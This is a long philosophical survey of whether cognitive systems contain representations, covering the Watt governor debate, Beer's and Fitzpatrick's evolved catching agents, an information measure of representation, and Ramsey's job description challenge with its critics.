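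Bechtel also denied that influence in both directions rules out representation. A car's speedometer supports him, because its needle lags slightly behind the speed and also affects it when a driver sees the needle rise too far and eases off the pedal. Nobody concludes from this that the needle does not represent the speed. The comparison is limited, though, because the governor's user is a valve, which does not understand the arm angle as a driver understands the needle.

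The more serious worry about Bechtel's definition is that it includes too much. The spindle's speed carries information about the flywheel, and the arms respond to it, so the spindle seems to represent the flywheel's speed to the arms. The valve responds to the linkage, which in turn represents the angle of the arms. If so, many ordinary machines are full of representations, and finding some in the brain would reveal little that is special to minds. This kind of worry motivates William Ramsey's job description challenge.

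Bechtel called the governor's representation very low-level, like those in the frog's retina, and did not present the governor as an interesting case. He suggested that supporters of the dynamical approach may really have been objecting to higher-level representations, such as concepts and sentences. In his view, dynamical models do offer a new format for representations. A representation in a dynamical model can change continuously as part of the process itself, whereas in a traditional program it is often an item that stays in memory until a rule operates on it.

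### Three more definitions

In 2000 Arthur Markman and Eric Dietrich, two American cognitive scientists, proposed widening the usual notion of representation to cover the ideas of its critics. They started from what they took to be common ground, that cognition needs internal states that carry information and mediate between a system's surroundings and its behaviour. The governor's arm angle fits this description easily. It mediates between the flywheel and the valve, and it carries information about the engine's speed despite the lag, since the engine usually runs faster when the arms are at 57 degrees than when they are at 38.

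In a reply, *Dynamical explanation and mental representations*, Chemero (2001) denied that there was any such common ground, because many dynamicists reject representations altogether. He is right about what dynamicists believe. But under Markman and Dietrich's definition, even a steam governor has representations, so a dynamicist who says that brains have none would have to show that brains lack something the governor has. Rejecting the definition is a more promising approach for dynamicists.

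John Haugeland's definition, which Clark and Toribio had used against Brooks, is much stricter. It requires an inner stand-in that can guide the system's behaviour when what it stands for is not reliably present, and that belongs to a more general scheme in which other states would stand for other things. The governor meets the second condition, since different arm angles correspond to different speeds. But it fails the first, because if the belt that turns the spindle breaks, the arms drop, the valve opens wide, and the engine races. Without that connection, the arms' angle can't guide the valve according to the engine's speed, so on Haugeland's definition it represents nothing.

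Van Gelder based his definition on Haugeland's and kept the general scheme, but the wording that Bechtel quoted leaves out the condition about things that are not reliably present. That condition would have given van Gelder a much better argument than the four he gave, and it distinguishes his two governors roughly as he wanted. The computational governor calculates with a stored number after it has finished measuring, and the number would remain if the belt broke during the calculation. The number therefore has a very limited independence from the flywheel, which the arms of Watt's governor lack.

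Chemero (2000), in *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, gave a teleological definition, one that depends on what the parts of a system are for. A state must meet three conditions to count as a representation. First, it must stand between a producer and a consumer that have come to fit each other, for example through design or evolution. Second, its function must be to adapt the consumer to some feature of the surroundings, and it must lead the system to behave as if that feature were there even when it isn't. Third, there must be other possible states of the same kind that adapt the consumer to other features. The first two conditions resemble Millikan's account of the beavers, and the third resembles Haugeland's general scheme.

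The governor meets all three conditions of this definition. Watt's design fits the arms to the valve, the function of the arms' angle is to adapt the valve to the engine's speed, and other angles adapt it to other speeds. When the engine speeds up, the arms lag behind, and the valve stays open as if the engine were still running slowly. This definition allows a state to be wrong about something that is constantly acting on it, whereas Haugeland's requires that the state can still work when that thing is absent.

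| Definition | Does the arm angle represent the speed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bechtel | Yes | The valve uses the angle, which carries information about the speed |
| Markman and Dietrich | Yes | The angle is an internal state that carries information and lies between the flywheel and the valve |
| Haugeland | No | The angle can't guide the valve once the arms lose contact with the flywheel |
| Chemero | Yes | The angle has the function of adapting the valve to the speed, and other angles do so for other speeds |

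None of these writers disagrees about how the governor works. They could all accept the equation and the lag, and they would all expect the engine to race if the belt broke. No further measurement of the arms would change any row of the table, so their dispute over whether the arm angle is a representation is about what the word means.

A representationalist who uses a broad definition can easily show that brains contain representations, but this shows only that brains are like governors in one respect. On Haugeland's stricter definition, the claim is much more informative about brains and harder to establish. It would be a mistake to treat a proof that uses the broad definition as support for the claim in the stricter sense.

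### Whether the word explains anything

Chemero distinguished the ontological thesis, that cognitive systems contain no representations, from the epistemological thesis, that the best explanations of cognition don't refer to them. He thought the ontological thesis was probably false, given the assumptions both sides bring to the debate, because if even a governor meets a reasonable definition of representation, brains almost certainly will too. He argued that the epistemological thesis might still be true.

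The equation for the governor's arms, together with a detailed equation for the engine, would let us calculate the engine's speed and the arms' angle at every moment. Saying that the angle represents the speed then does not seem to add a prediction.

A repair is a good test of the rival definitions. The formula for the equilibrium angle ignores the weight of the arms. CodeCogs' *Centifugal and Inertia Engine Governors*, a page for engineering students, gives a fuller version that multiplies g / (l(nω)²) by (M + m/2)/(M + m/3), where M is the mass of the ball and m the mass of the arm. If a mechanic replaces very light arms with arms as heavy as the balls, the factor becomes 1.125, and at 6 radians per second the arms settle at 52 degrees instead of 57. Unless the mechanic adjusts the linkage, the valve will be too far open at that speed, and the engine will run faster than before.

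A representationalist can explain this fault by saying that the new arms represent the speed in a different code, while the linkage still follows the old one. This explanation is short and easy to understand, and it also applies to a governor that measures speed electrically, for which the equation about balls and gravity would be useless. But the equations also predict the fault and its size, so the epistemological thesis looks reasonable for this machine. Nobody has a complete set of equations for a brain, so an explanation that leaves out most of the physical detail may be the only one available there.

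Chemero acknowledged that the epistemological thesis faces a serious difficulty, because a theory should also help scientists discover things. Someone who thinks that a rat's brain represents places will look for cells that fire when the rat is in particular places, while someone who has only equations for the rat's movements may not know where to look next. He compared the problem with a dispute among physicists in the early twentieth century, in which Ernst Mach thought that physics could do without atoms and Ludwig Boltzmann defended them partly because thinking about atoms led to new results. The comparison is not encouraging for anti-representationalists, since atoms turned out to exist and physicists needed them.

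### From the governor to the mind

Unlike Bechtel, the philosopher Chris Eliasmith agreed with van Gelder that the governor is not representational. His main objection, in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* (1997), was that this does not show that minds lack representations. He asked what the brain is supposed to have in common with the governor.

Van Gelder had suggested that minds might be more like the governor than like a Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing defined in 1936. Eliasmith replied that the two can't play the same role. The Turing machine has an exact mathematical definition, and mathematicians have proved it equivalent to other definitions of computation, so a theorist can work out whether something belongs to the same class. The governor is a particular physical device, and van Gelder gave no formal test of whether another system is relevantly similar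 to it. He also didn't propose that brains are made of many small governors, as they are made of neurons. Eliasmith concluded that the governor can only be an example or an analogy, and an analogy doesn't show which of the governor's features carry over to minds.

Eliasmith also found van Gelder inconsistent. Van Gelder allowed that dynamical models of the mind could include representations, and suggested that these might be trajectories (the paths a system takes through its possible states) or attractors (the states it tends to settle into). Eliasmith asked why the governor should then count as non-representational. The question is fair, because at a steady 6 radians per second the arms' angle of 57 degrees is itself an attractor.

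To show that the approach could deal with high-level thinking, van Gelder had used a model of decision-making developed by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend. Its linked differential equations describe how motivation, preference, consumption and movement towards a single desired object influence one another. Eliasmith pointed out that the psychologists describe their work as computational. He also thought it odd that they spoke of difficult personal decisions but modelled the decision to eat.

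In a later paper, *Moving Beyond Metaphors*, Eliasmith (2003) treated the governor as a standard example of classical control theory, the engineering of the 1940s that described a system by its inputs and outputs alone. Cyberneticists had already tried to explain living things in this way. The classical methods could handle only one variable at a time and made no allowance for noise, and Eliasmith thought them probably too limited for anything as complex as a brain. From the 1960s, control engineers improved on them by including a system's internal states in their descriptions. Eliasmith recommended this modern theory for the brain, together with an account of representation in which neurons represent something only if the information they encode can also be decoded. This condition does not seem to exclude the governor, since the arms turn speed into an angle and the linkage turns the angle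 into a valve setting.

*Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) argues that critics of representation have relied too much on intuitions about simple systems such as the governor. It offers another machine as a metaphor, the MONIAC, a computer that the economist Bill Phillips built in 1949 to model a national economy with water flowing through tanks and pipes. The MONIAC is also a dynamical system, since its water levels change continuously and affect one another, but explaining its purpose requires saying that the water stands for money. A machine can therefore have the continuous mutual influence that van Gelder thought decisive and still contain representations, although in this case economists supply the meaning.

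Van Gelder's example shows that a device can keep an engine at a steady speed without measuring, comparing and calculating. But as evidence about minds, it has the same weakness that Clark and Toribio found in Brooks's robots, because the engine's speed is always present to act on the governor's arms. Randall Beer studied a task closer to thinking by evolving small simulated agents that had to tell one kind of object from another.

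## Searching for representations inside small evolved agents

Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to set up the network that controlled his agent, avoiding the engineering method that, according to Cliff and Noble, guarantees representations in the finished machine. The algorithm starts with a population of random networks, tests each one on a task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. It selects only for success at the task, and the researcher then studies the best network to learn how it works. Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005) valued the method because it produces complete agents with "minimal (or controllable) prejudices", and Harvey thought such working models could help settle basic questions about cognition. Some prejudices remain, because the researcher still chooses the task, the body and the type of network.

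### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed a simulated agent that moves left and right along the floor while objects fall towards it one at a time. It has to end up underneath circles and well away from diamonds. The circles are 30 units across, the same width as the agent's body. The diamonds have sides of 30 units, so they are about 42 units wide from corner to corner. Seven rays fan out upwards from the agent, and when an object crosses a ray, that ray's sensor produces a stronger signal the closer the object is.

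The network has fourteen units. Seven sensor units feed five middle units, which also influence one another, and the middle units drive two motor units that push the agent in opposite directions. The state s of a middle or motor unit changes according to

τ ds/dt = −s + w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + …

Here o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs of the units connected to it, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the strengths of those connections, which are negative if one unit inhibits another. The time constant τ (tau) sets how quickly the unit responds. If the inputs suddenly change and then stay fixed, s moves about 63% of the way to its new value in time τ. Each unit therefore lags behind its inputs, which turned out to be important.

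Beer ran the evolutionary algorithm fourteen times with minor variations, and seven runs produced agents that scored above 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used to evolve it and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. It first moves underneath the object, whatever its shape, and then sweeps from side to side. The sweeps get smaller until the agent stops if the object is a circle, but the agent moves away if it is a diamond.

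To find out which feature the agent uses, Beer tested it on shapes with only some of a diamond's corners. One side corner was enough to make the agent avoid the shape, while the bottom corner made little difference, so the agent relies mainly on width. He also swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments during the fall. The result changed several times as he varied the moment of the swap, and the agent could still change its response until very late. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to say the agent has decided before its movement shows the decision.

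### What Beer found in place of a circle detector

Beer worked out what the agent would do if an object were held still at each point in its field of view. The network would settle into a steady state, and the agent would move towards the object, move away from it, or stand still. The resulting map has regions of approach and avoidance, with a region of standing still in the middle. In that region the object covers the five central rays or all seven, and the sensors inhibit the middle units more than they excite them.

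The agent never reaches these steady states, because the object keeps falling and the units lag. It approaches a circle, overshoots, and turns back when the circle enters an approach region on the other side. After several crossings, it enters the still region with too little network activity to carry it through, and it stops under the circle. A diamond covers more rays at a given height, so its avoidance regions are larger and begin higher up. They push the agent away before it reaches the still region.

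If this explanation is right, the agent should catch some diamonds much wider than the ones it evolved to avoid, because widening a diamond moves the still region upwards, where it should meet earlier and earlier crossings. Beer tested this and found that the agent began to catch diamonds again at widths of about 48 to 54 units, and once more from about 59 units. It also caught some objects around 40 units wide, although it avoided slightly narrower ones. This pattern counts against the idea that part of the network measures width and compares it with a limit, since the agent would then avoid everything above the limit.

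Beer also correctly predicted that cutting the connection from one middle unit to another just as a circle entered the still region would make the agent avoid the circle. The second unit normally drives the sweep from left to right, and the first one stops it.

Beer found no circle or corner detector in the network, and no evidence that any combination of middle units represents the object's width. The middle units are active several times during a fall, for both shapes. Even the agent's errors did not seem to him to be misrepresentations. He compared them to a juggler's mistimed throw, because the agent fails when its internal state gets out of step with the falling object.

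The network also cannot tell the shapes apart by itself. If an object hangs motionless at a height of 75 units, the agent moves under a circle and avoids a diamond, but at 50 units it does the opposite. In a normal fall, the agent has already caught or avoided the object by the time it gets that low, so the reversal does not affect the result.

Beer's study makes it very unlikely that the network contains a symbol for "circle". It is less convincing about other kinds of representation, because Beer did not give a test that a pattern of activity would have to pass to count as one. He thought the word "representation" was too malleable for such findings ever to disprove the claim that minds contain representations. But he warned that if the word came to mean nothing more than a correlated internal state, that claim would lose its empirical force.

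### A second agent with a different mechanism

When Beer first described these agents in 1996, he left open whether they contained circle or diamond detectors. Paul Fitzpatrick of MIT took up the question in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, using an agent evolved to nearly the same design. He also found that the agent used width to tell the shapes apart. It treated a circle widened to 42 units as a diamond, and a diamond shrunk to 30 units as a circle.

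Fitzpatrick then gave one sensor the signal it would have received from the other shape, leaving the other six unchanged. Only two of the seven sensors made much difference. The periods when these two sensors were active overlapped as the agent moved past a diamond, but were separated by a gap as it moved past a circle. By lengthening or shortening the gap, Fitzpatrick could make the agent catch or avoid an object.

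He also "kicked" the middle units, slightly changing the activity of one unit at a particular time. For three of the five, a kick made little difference at any time. The other two were sensitive only during a limited period, when a kick could make the agent respond as if the object had the other shape.

The activity of these two units in that period is related to the shape and affects what the agent does. Fitzpatrick admitted that it therefore had something in common with a representation, but he preferred to call it a bifurcation, a point where a small difference sends a dynamical system down one of two paths. The same units mean something else earlier and later, if they mean anything, and a different pair plays this role when the object starts on the agent's other side. He also found nothing in the agent that clearly used a representation.

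The first two reasons seem weak to me. A computer may store a number in one place for a fraction of a second and then reuse that place, but nobody concludes that the number represented nothing. The lack of a user is a better reason, although Bechtel, who accepted a steam valve as a user, would presumably accept the motor units too. Fitzpatrick also mentioned another evolved agent with a unit that was highly active for diamonds and much less active for circles, but he denied that even this unit would show that the agent itself used a representation.

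### Tasks that need memory

Beer granted some truth to the objection that his agent's task is not representation-hungry enough, because the object is always in view. He answered that the object alone does not determine the agent's behaviour, since the same sensor readings can lead to different movements depending on the network's internal state. But he did not think this made the state a representation, because physical systems in general have internal states.

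Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, tested the objection experimentally. He counted an internal state as a representation if it stood in for something, and looked for such states in agents that sorted objects into categories. He found none in his first experiment, but agents with no internal states could also do that task well, so the result is weak evidence about whether cognition needs representations. When he made the task more representation-hungry, the agents' internal states did count as representations. These results suggest that Beer's conclusion may depend on the task Beer chose.

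Manicka and Harvey (2008), in *'Psychoanalysis' of a Minimal Agent*, evolved networks for the Secretary problem, a task that needs memory. An agent receives a sequence of numbers from an unknown range and may pick only one, at the moment it appears. In the textbook version, the best strategy is to let about the first 37% go by and then take the first number higher than all of them. An agent that follows this strategy needs some lasting trace of the highest number so far. The evolved networks' strategies resembled the known best one. Manicka and Harvey also found that very different mechanisms could do equally well, so it is risky to infer from an agent's success how its network stores the information it needs.

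### A number for how much an agent represents

Whether a state "stands in" for something may still be a matter of judgement. In *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2013) proposed measuring representation instead. Following Haugeland, they defined it as information about the environment that a system's internal states hold beyond what its sensors supply at that moment, and they called the amount R.

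The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let E be the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors, and M the internal state, or memory. The formula for R is then equivalent to

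R = H(E given S) − H(E given S and M).

The first term is how uncertain someone would be about the environment after reading only the sensors, and the second is how uncertain they would be after also reading the memory.

Suppose that a block is moving either left or right, with equal probability, and that the sensors give the same reading in both cases. One bit of memory matches the block's direction 90% of the time. The sensors give no help, so H(E given S) is 1 bit. Someone who reads the memory as well still has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the remaining uncertainty is

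−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits.

R is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. R would be 1 if the memory were always right and 0 if it matched the direction only half the time. It would also be 0 if the sensors already showed the direction, however accurate the memory was.

### Two kinds of evolved network

Marstaller and his colleagues made Beer's task harder. A block either two or four units wide falls diagonally through a 20-by-20 grid, and the agent has to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The agent has two sensors on each side of a blind spot two units wide, and the sensors register only whether something is directly above them. Most readings fit blocks of either size, so the agent has to compare readings from at least two moments to work out the block's size and where it will land.

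They evolved two kinds of network, each with four sensor units, ten internal units and two motor units. One was an ordinary artificial neural network. The other, which they called a Markov brain, had units that were either on or off and changed according to evolved logical rules. They evolved each kind 200 times, for 10,000 generations each time.

Marstaller and colleagues report that 18 of the 200 Markov brains evolved to perfect scores, while the best neural networks made the right choice in 77 of 80 trials. R rose over the generations in both kinds and reached higher values in the Markov brains. At the end of evolution, Markov brains with a higher R tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.55), but R was not significantly related to performance among the neural networks. Marstaller and colleagues expected R to predict how well any cognitive system adapts, and the neural network results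 do not support this.

Other measurements help show that the Markov brains used what they stored. As they evolved, their next movement became harder to predict from their current sensor readings and depended more on their internal states. In both kinds of network, the internal states shared more information with the environment as it had been two steps earlier than with the current environment. Some internal units carried information mainly about one feature, such as the block's direction, and others carried information about several.

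### What R leaves out

R can be high even if nothing uses the information. Marstaller and colleagues wanted their definition to exclude a digital camera, because its internal states depend entirely on its sensors. But if someone photographs a bridge and then points the camera at the sky, the stored picture carries information about the bridge that the sensor no longer supplies. R is then above zero, although the camera does nothing with the information. For the camera, the picture is at most a natural sign, like a tree's rings. The Markov brains' performance is evidence that they use their information, but performance is not part of the formula for R. Fitzpatrick's kicks have the opposite limitation, since they show that a state affects behaviour but not what, if anything, it is about.

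R also does not identify misrepresentation. In the example, a memory bit that was always wrong would give the same R as one that was always right, because a reader who knew it was always wrong could reverse it. To call a value an error, we have to know which value stands for "left", and the natural way to find out is to look at how the motors respond to it, which brings back the question of the user.

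Another difficulty is that researchers have to choose which features of the environment to measure. Marstaller and colleagues reduced 1,600 possible situations to four yes-or-no questions: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the left or right, whether it is large or small, and which way it is moving. They admitted that this "reveals a bias" about what matters. Researchers who look for chosen features inside large neural networks face the same difficulty. In Fitzpatrick's agent, the activity of every middle unit was related to the object's width. If the units carry any information about width beyond what the sensors supply at the time, then R for width is above zero and the agent contains a representation by this measure, although Fitzpatrick found none.

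Marstaller and colleagues also say that information about imagined worlds does not count towards R. The measure therefore leaves out one of the main kinds of case that Clark and Toribio called representation-hungry.

Rocha and Hordijk (2005) applied a stricter test in *Material Representations* and reached a different answer. They took genes as their model and required a representation to be an inert structure that stores information for building something else. DNA does little by itself, but cells use it to make proteins. Rocha and Hordijk evolved cellular automata, which are arrays of cells that each change state according to the states of their neighbours, and studied the automata's moving patterns, or "particles". The particles met some of the criteria for representations but lacked an essential one.

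### Wheeler's two challenges

In *Friends Reunited?*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler described two challenges that evolutionary robotics poses to explanations that appeal to inner representations. The first, "nontrivial causal spread", arises when the body or the surroundings produce flexible behaviour that we would normally credit to representations in the brain. The second, "continuous reciprocal causation", is constant mutual influence between parts.

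Beer's agent shows causal spread well, because much of its skill comes from how its own sweeping and the object's fall change the sensor signals. Wheeler thought that representationalists could answer this challenge. The 2002 version of *Friends Reunited?* explains that the neural part can count as representational even if it is the source of only some of the flexibility, provided that it has two further features. One is arbitrariness, which means roughly that a state does its job because of the information it carries, so a physically different state could do the same job, as a traffic light could use another colour for "stop". The other is homuncularity, which means that the system consists of parts that do separate jobs and communicate, like the team of little people that Harvey imagined inside a computer program.

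Continuous reciprocal causation threatens this answer. If the contribution of each part changes greatly from moment to moment, nobody can divide the system into parts with separate functions, so it fails the homuncularity condition. Wheeler considered this a "stern test" for the idea of representation, and did not think the notion of computation could be saved in the same way.

Beer's network passes part of the test. Its units constantly influence one another, but Beer could still identify one that drives a sweep and another that stops it, and he confirmed this by cutting the link between them. However, these jobs concern movement, and none is to signal the object's shape. A network of fourteen units is also much easier to divide up than a brain. Wheeler thought it far from clear whether biological nervous systems have enough continuous reciprocal causation to rule out representations.

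## Which internal states earn the name, and how they get their content

Fitzpatrick denied that a unit active mainly for diamonds would show that an evolved agent used a representation. Many neuroscientists would have called such a unit a diamond detector and said without further argument that it represented diamonds. The American philosopher William Ramsey objected to this habit in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He accepted that some theories of the mind contain representations, but thought that many neuroscientists and builders of neural networks use the word for states that do a quite different job.

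### The job description challenge

Philosophers had mostly asked where a representation's content comes from. In his book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey separated this from the question of how a state serves as a representation at all. His example is a compass. The needle's position depends on the direction of magnetic north, which explains why the needle is about north. It serves as a representation because someone reads it to find the way, and a person could understand the magnetism without knowing about this use.

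Nobody inside the brain reads its states as a person reads a gauge, so a theorist has to explain in physical or computational terms what an inner representation does, and that job must still be recognisable as representing. Ramsey called this the job description challenge. He compared failing it to positing a pump in some organic process and, when asked how it pumps, answering only that it absorbs a chemical, which would make it a sponge.

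A job description of a representation can explain too little or include too much. If a theorist says only that one part of the brain "interprets" another's signals, that part is a homunculus. Ramsey made roughly this complaint about Millikan's consumers. At the other extreme, the AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote in 1980 that one thing designates another if a process that takes in the first behaves in a way that depends on the second. Ramsey objected that the way his digestion handles a beer depends on what he ate for lunch, yet the beer does not designate his lunch.

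Ramsey thought that the ordinary notion of representation, like that of a game, covers a cluster of cases without a common essence, so he did not offer a better definition. He instead examined the notions that scientists use and asked whether the states they describe do something we would naturally recognise as representing. He admitted that this requires a judgement call.

Scientists might reply that they can define their terms as they like. The psychologist Herbert Roitblat, for example, defined a representation as any internal change that experience causes, and thought the existence of representations was hardly worth disputing. By that definition, a knee left stiff by a fall is a representation. Ramsey answered that researchers who posit representations also expect to explain mistakes by false representations, and that requires states that can be false.

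### Four notions of representation

Ramsey found two notions of representation in theories that treat the mind as a computer working on symbols, and both passed his test. The input-output notion comes from explaining a large computation by smaller ones. Suppose a calculator multiplies 23 by 4 by repeated addition, going from 23 to 46, 69 and 92. The part that adds merely turns some patterns of voltage into others, and it counts as an adder only if the patterns stand for numbers. Anyone who explains the multiplication this way is therefore committed to representations inside the machine.

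In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) found this unconvincing. We break a task down to reach parts too simple to deal with the task's subject matter, so it would be odd if those parts still represented it. The objection is stronger for a chess program, whose smallest parts only compare bits, than for the calculator, where both the whole and the part deal with numbers.

The structural notion applies to states that represent things the way a map does. One of Ramsey's examples is a family tree. A program that stores who is whose parent can work out that two people are cousins, because the links between its symbols match the links in the family. It is hard to explain why the answer is right without treating the symbols as standing for those people.

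Ramsey rejected the two notions of representation that he found mostly in neuroscience and neural network research. On the receptor notion, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. On the tacit notion, a network represents what it knows through all its connection strengths together, although no single connection stands for anything. Ramsey objected that the connections only dispose the network to respond in certain ways, and many things have dispositions without representing anything. Morgan answered that a computer may also scatter a symbol across its memory, and that only the way the processor reads it determines which symbol it is. The comparison helps the tacit notion only if something in the network reads the connections in a similar way.

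| Notion | What is supposed to make a state a representation | Ramsey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output | A smaller computation inside a larger one takes it in or puts it out | Passes |
| Structural | It is part of an inner model whose relations match those of the thing modelled | Passes |
| Receptor | Something outside reliably causes it | Fails |
| Tacit | It disposes the whole system to act as if it knew something | Fails |

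### An edge detector, a flytrap and a toy car

In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that fire most when an edge at a certain angle crosses a certain part of the visual field. Textbooks call them edge detectors. According to the receptor notion of representation, each cell represents an edge because edges reliably make it fire. As *Representation Re-construed* reports, Ramsey thought that the same reasoning would apply to a Venus flytrap. When an insect or another object of a suitable size touches the leaf, a mechanism responds and the leaf snaps shut. This causal sequence fully explains the closing without saying that anything in the plant stands for an insect.

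Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, gives another example of Ramsey's point. The immune system reliably reacts to infections, but we do not say that its job is to represent them. If reliable reaction were enough, Ramsey wrote, the claim that cognition involves representations would become the "remarkably boring thesis" that cognition involves states triggered by specific conditions.

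Ramsey used two toy cars that have to follow an S-shaped road to illustrate the difference between receptors and maps. The first has a rod connected to its steering, and when something pushes the rod in, the wheel turns the other way. If a wall runs along the road, the car turns away from the wall whenever it gets too close. The second car has an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder travels along the groove, and the groove's direction at the rudder's position sets the direction of the front wheels.

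Suppose the road bends left after 2 metres and right after 6, and the groove, at a scale of one centimetre to the metre, bends left after 2 centimetres and right after 6. When the rudder reaches the groove's second bend, the car turns right, although nothing about the road acts on the steering at that moment. The turn keeps the car on the road only because the groove and the road have the same shape.

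The two cars behave differently on a mirror image of the road. The car with the rod still follows the wall, but the car with the groove turns left where the road goes right, much as the driver with the false map ends up at a river without a bridge. Neither car has a driver, so the groove can serve as a map without a homunculus to read it. Ramsey concluded that the groove is a representation and the rod is not, and he thought that edge detectors, as scientists usually describe them, are like the rod.

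However, the groove steers the car correctly only if the rudder moves along it in step with the car. If the wheels spin on the spot for the equivalent of a metre between the two bends, the rudder reaches the groove's second bend when the car has covered only 5 metres, and the car turns too soon. The second car therefore needs a part whose position reliably depends on the distance travelled, and this part looks much like a receptor.

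### A drift that nobody noticed

Since the 1980s, many researchers had moved from symbolic programs to neural networks and the study of the brain. Ramsey concluded that if the older theories posit real representations and most of the newer ones posit only receptors and dispositions, cognitive science has been moving away from representation. He thinks nobody noticed because everyone kept using the word, and that some current theories are closer to behaviourism than their authors think.

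Ramsey compared this with the celestial spheres. In Ptolemy's astronomy, solid spheres carried the stars around the Earth. Once Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns, the stars no longer had to move, but astronomers kept the spheres for a long time. Ramsey thought that the newer theories of the mind may well be right, in which case psychology might have to give up the idea that people have beliefs.

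The most common objection is that he misread the history of neural networks. Morgan pointed out, as several others had, that even the simple layered networks of the 1980s were thought to contain structural representations. Researchers compared the patterns of activity that different inputs produced in a network's middle layer and found that similar things produced similar patterns. The distances between the patterns therefore matched the similarities between categories in the world, and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland took this to be how the networks worked.

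The philosopher Oron Shagrir added an example from neuroscience, a model of how the brain tracks the direction of the eyes. The model is a network whose stable states form a continuous line. Each state corresponds to one eye position, and neighbouring states correspond to neighbouring positions. Models of movement control often contain a "forward model", which predicts what a motor command will do. Ramsey had allowed for exceptions of this kind, but Morgan replied that they are central to neuroscience.

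This is a strong objection to the claim of a general drift, but it does not help a researcher whose only reason for saying that a cell represents faces is that it fires when the animal sees a face.

### Defending receptors

Of the versions of the receptor notion, Ramsey took Dretske's theory most seriously. On that theory, a natural sign becomes a representation by acquiring the job of indicating something. Ramsey replied that a thing can be useful because it reliably depends on something else without representing it. For example, someone might plant a tree where its shadow will cool the porch in the afternoon. The plan relies on how the shadow depends on the sun's position, but the shadow's job is to give shade. If the owner also used the shadow to tell the time, it would be a representation too.

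Morgan answered that this shows only that a receptor need not be a representation. Fruit flies have cells that respond to temperature and help them avoid dangerous heat, but the cells could still also inform the fly where the heat is. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, made a similar point about edge detectors. In theories of vision, the activity of these cells is part of the brain's wider model of the scene and stands in for edges when other processes use that model. Ramsey accepted this role as representational.

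Morgan also argued that there is no real distinction between receptors and structural representations. The activity of the fly's cells rises and falls with the temperature, so the relations between levels of activity match the relations between temperatures. Even a detector with only two states has a minimal structure. A car's oil light makes fewer distinctions than its fuel gauge, but both measure something. Structural representations also need a causal connection with the world, as the second toy car's slipping wheels show.

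If Morgan is right, the first car's rod is a representation as well, since whether it is pushed in matches whether the wall is near. Morgan did not take this as a victory for representationalists. Many plants have an internal clock that keeps time with day and night, and it meets the conditions for a structural representation, though plants do not have minds. Morgan reported that Ramsey accepted that plant clocks might count. Morgan concluded that structure does not distinguish mental representations from others, and that an account of memory, imagination and planning needs a richer notion than a detector or a structural representation.

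*Representation Re-construed* defends the way scientists already use the term "representation", and ties representations to systems that we regard as organisms. On this account, a receptor represents something if it belongs to a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour, and the organism's goals help settle the receptor's content. A frog's cells respond to a moving pellet as well as to a fly, but only the fly can feed the frog. An edge detector burns glucose whenever it fires, but calling it a representation of edges picks out the effect that matters to the animal's behaviour. The account explains why biologists talk this way but does not show that they are right to.

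Ward leaves the dispute about receptors open and extends Ramsey's challenge to states that direct action. Philosophers have mostly discussed states that describe the world, but blueprints guide builders, and markings on some flowers guide insects to a landing place. A directive state that only triggers a behaviour is the equivalent of a mere receptor. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract causes the contraction, but it would be odd to say it represents an order to contract. Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation only if it helps bring about an outcome without being tied to one behaviour. By this test, the goal in Mataric's robot Toto probably qualifies, because it brings the robot to the same door by either route.

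### Does similarity come too cheap?

Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, a review in the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, give four conditions for a structural representation:

1. The relations among its parts match relations among the parts of its target.
2. The system's behaviour depends on this match.
3. The system can use it when the target is not acting on the system, as a rat might plan a route before setting out.
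4. The system can detect errors in it, and usually corrects them.

These conditions are stricter than Ramsey's. His car with the groove fails the fourth, since nothing in the car changes when it hits a wall. Morgan notes that the groove guides the car only while the car is moving. Lee and Calder think meeting all four is enough for a state to be a representation, but leave room for other kinds.

The first condition is very easy to meet. A rat might live in a straight corridor with a water bottle 1 metre from its nest and a food tray 2 metres beyond the bottle. Three cells in its brain might each fire at a different one of these places, with the strength of the connection between any two cells equal to 6 divided by the distance in metres between their places. The strengths would then be 6 between nest and water, 3 between water and food, and 2 between nest and food. Mathematicians call such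 a matching an isomorphism if it pairs the members of two systems one to one and preserves their relations. A homomorphism also preserves relations, but may match several members of one system to a single member of the other.

Suppose three brothers are aged 10, 11 and 13. Their ages differ by 1, 2 and 3 years, so the rat's connections match these differences as well as they match the corridor, but the rat does not represent the brothers. Sprevak made the same objection to Ramsey, and added that a crude map of the United Kingdom can represent the country without matching it properly.

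Ramsey suggested that the scientist's question determines what an internal state represents. On this view, a map in a rat's brain is about the corridor because the scientist wants to explain how the rat gets around there. Morgan objected that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until scientists studied them.

A better answer adds causes and uses. The corridor, unlike the brothers, shaped the connections in the rat's brain, and the rat reaches the water because those connections match the corridor. The psychologist Randy Gallistel combines the two in his idea of a functioning homomorphism, a match that causal contact with the target creates and maintains, and that the animal uses in dealing with the target.

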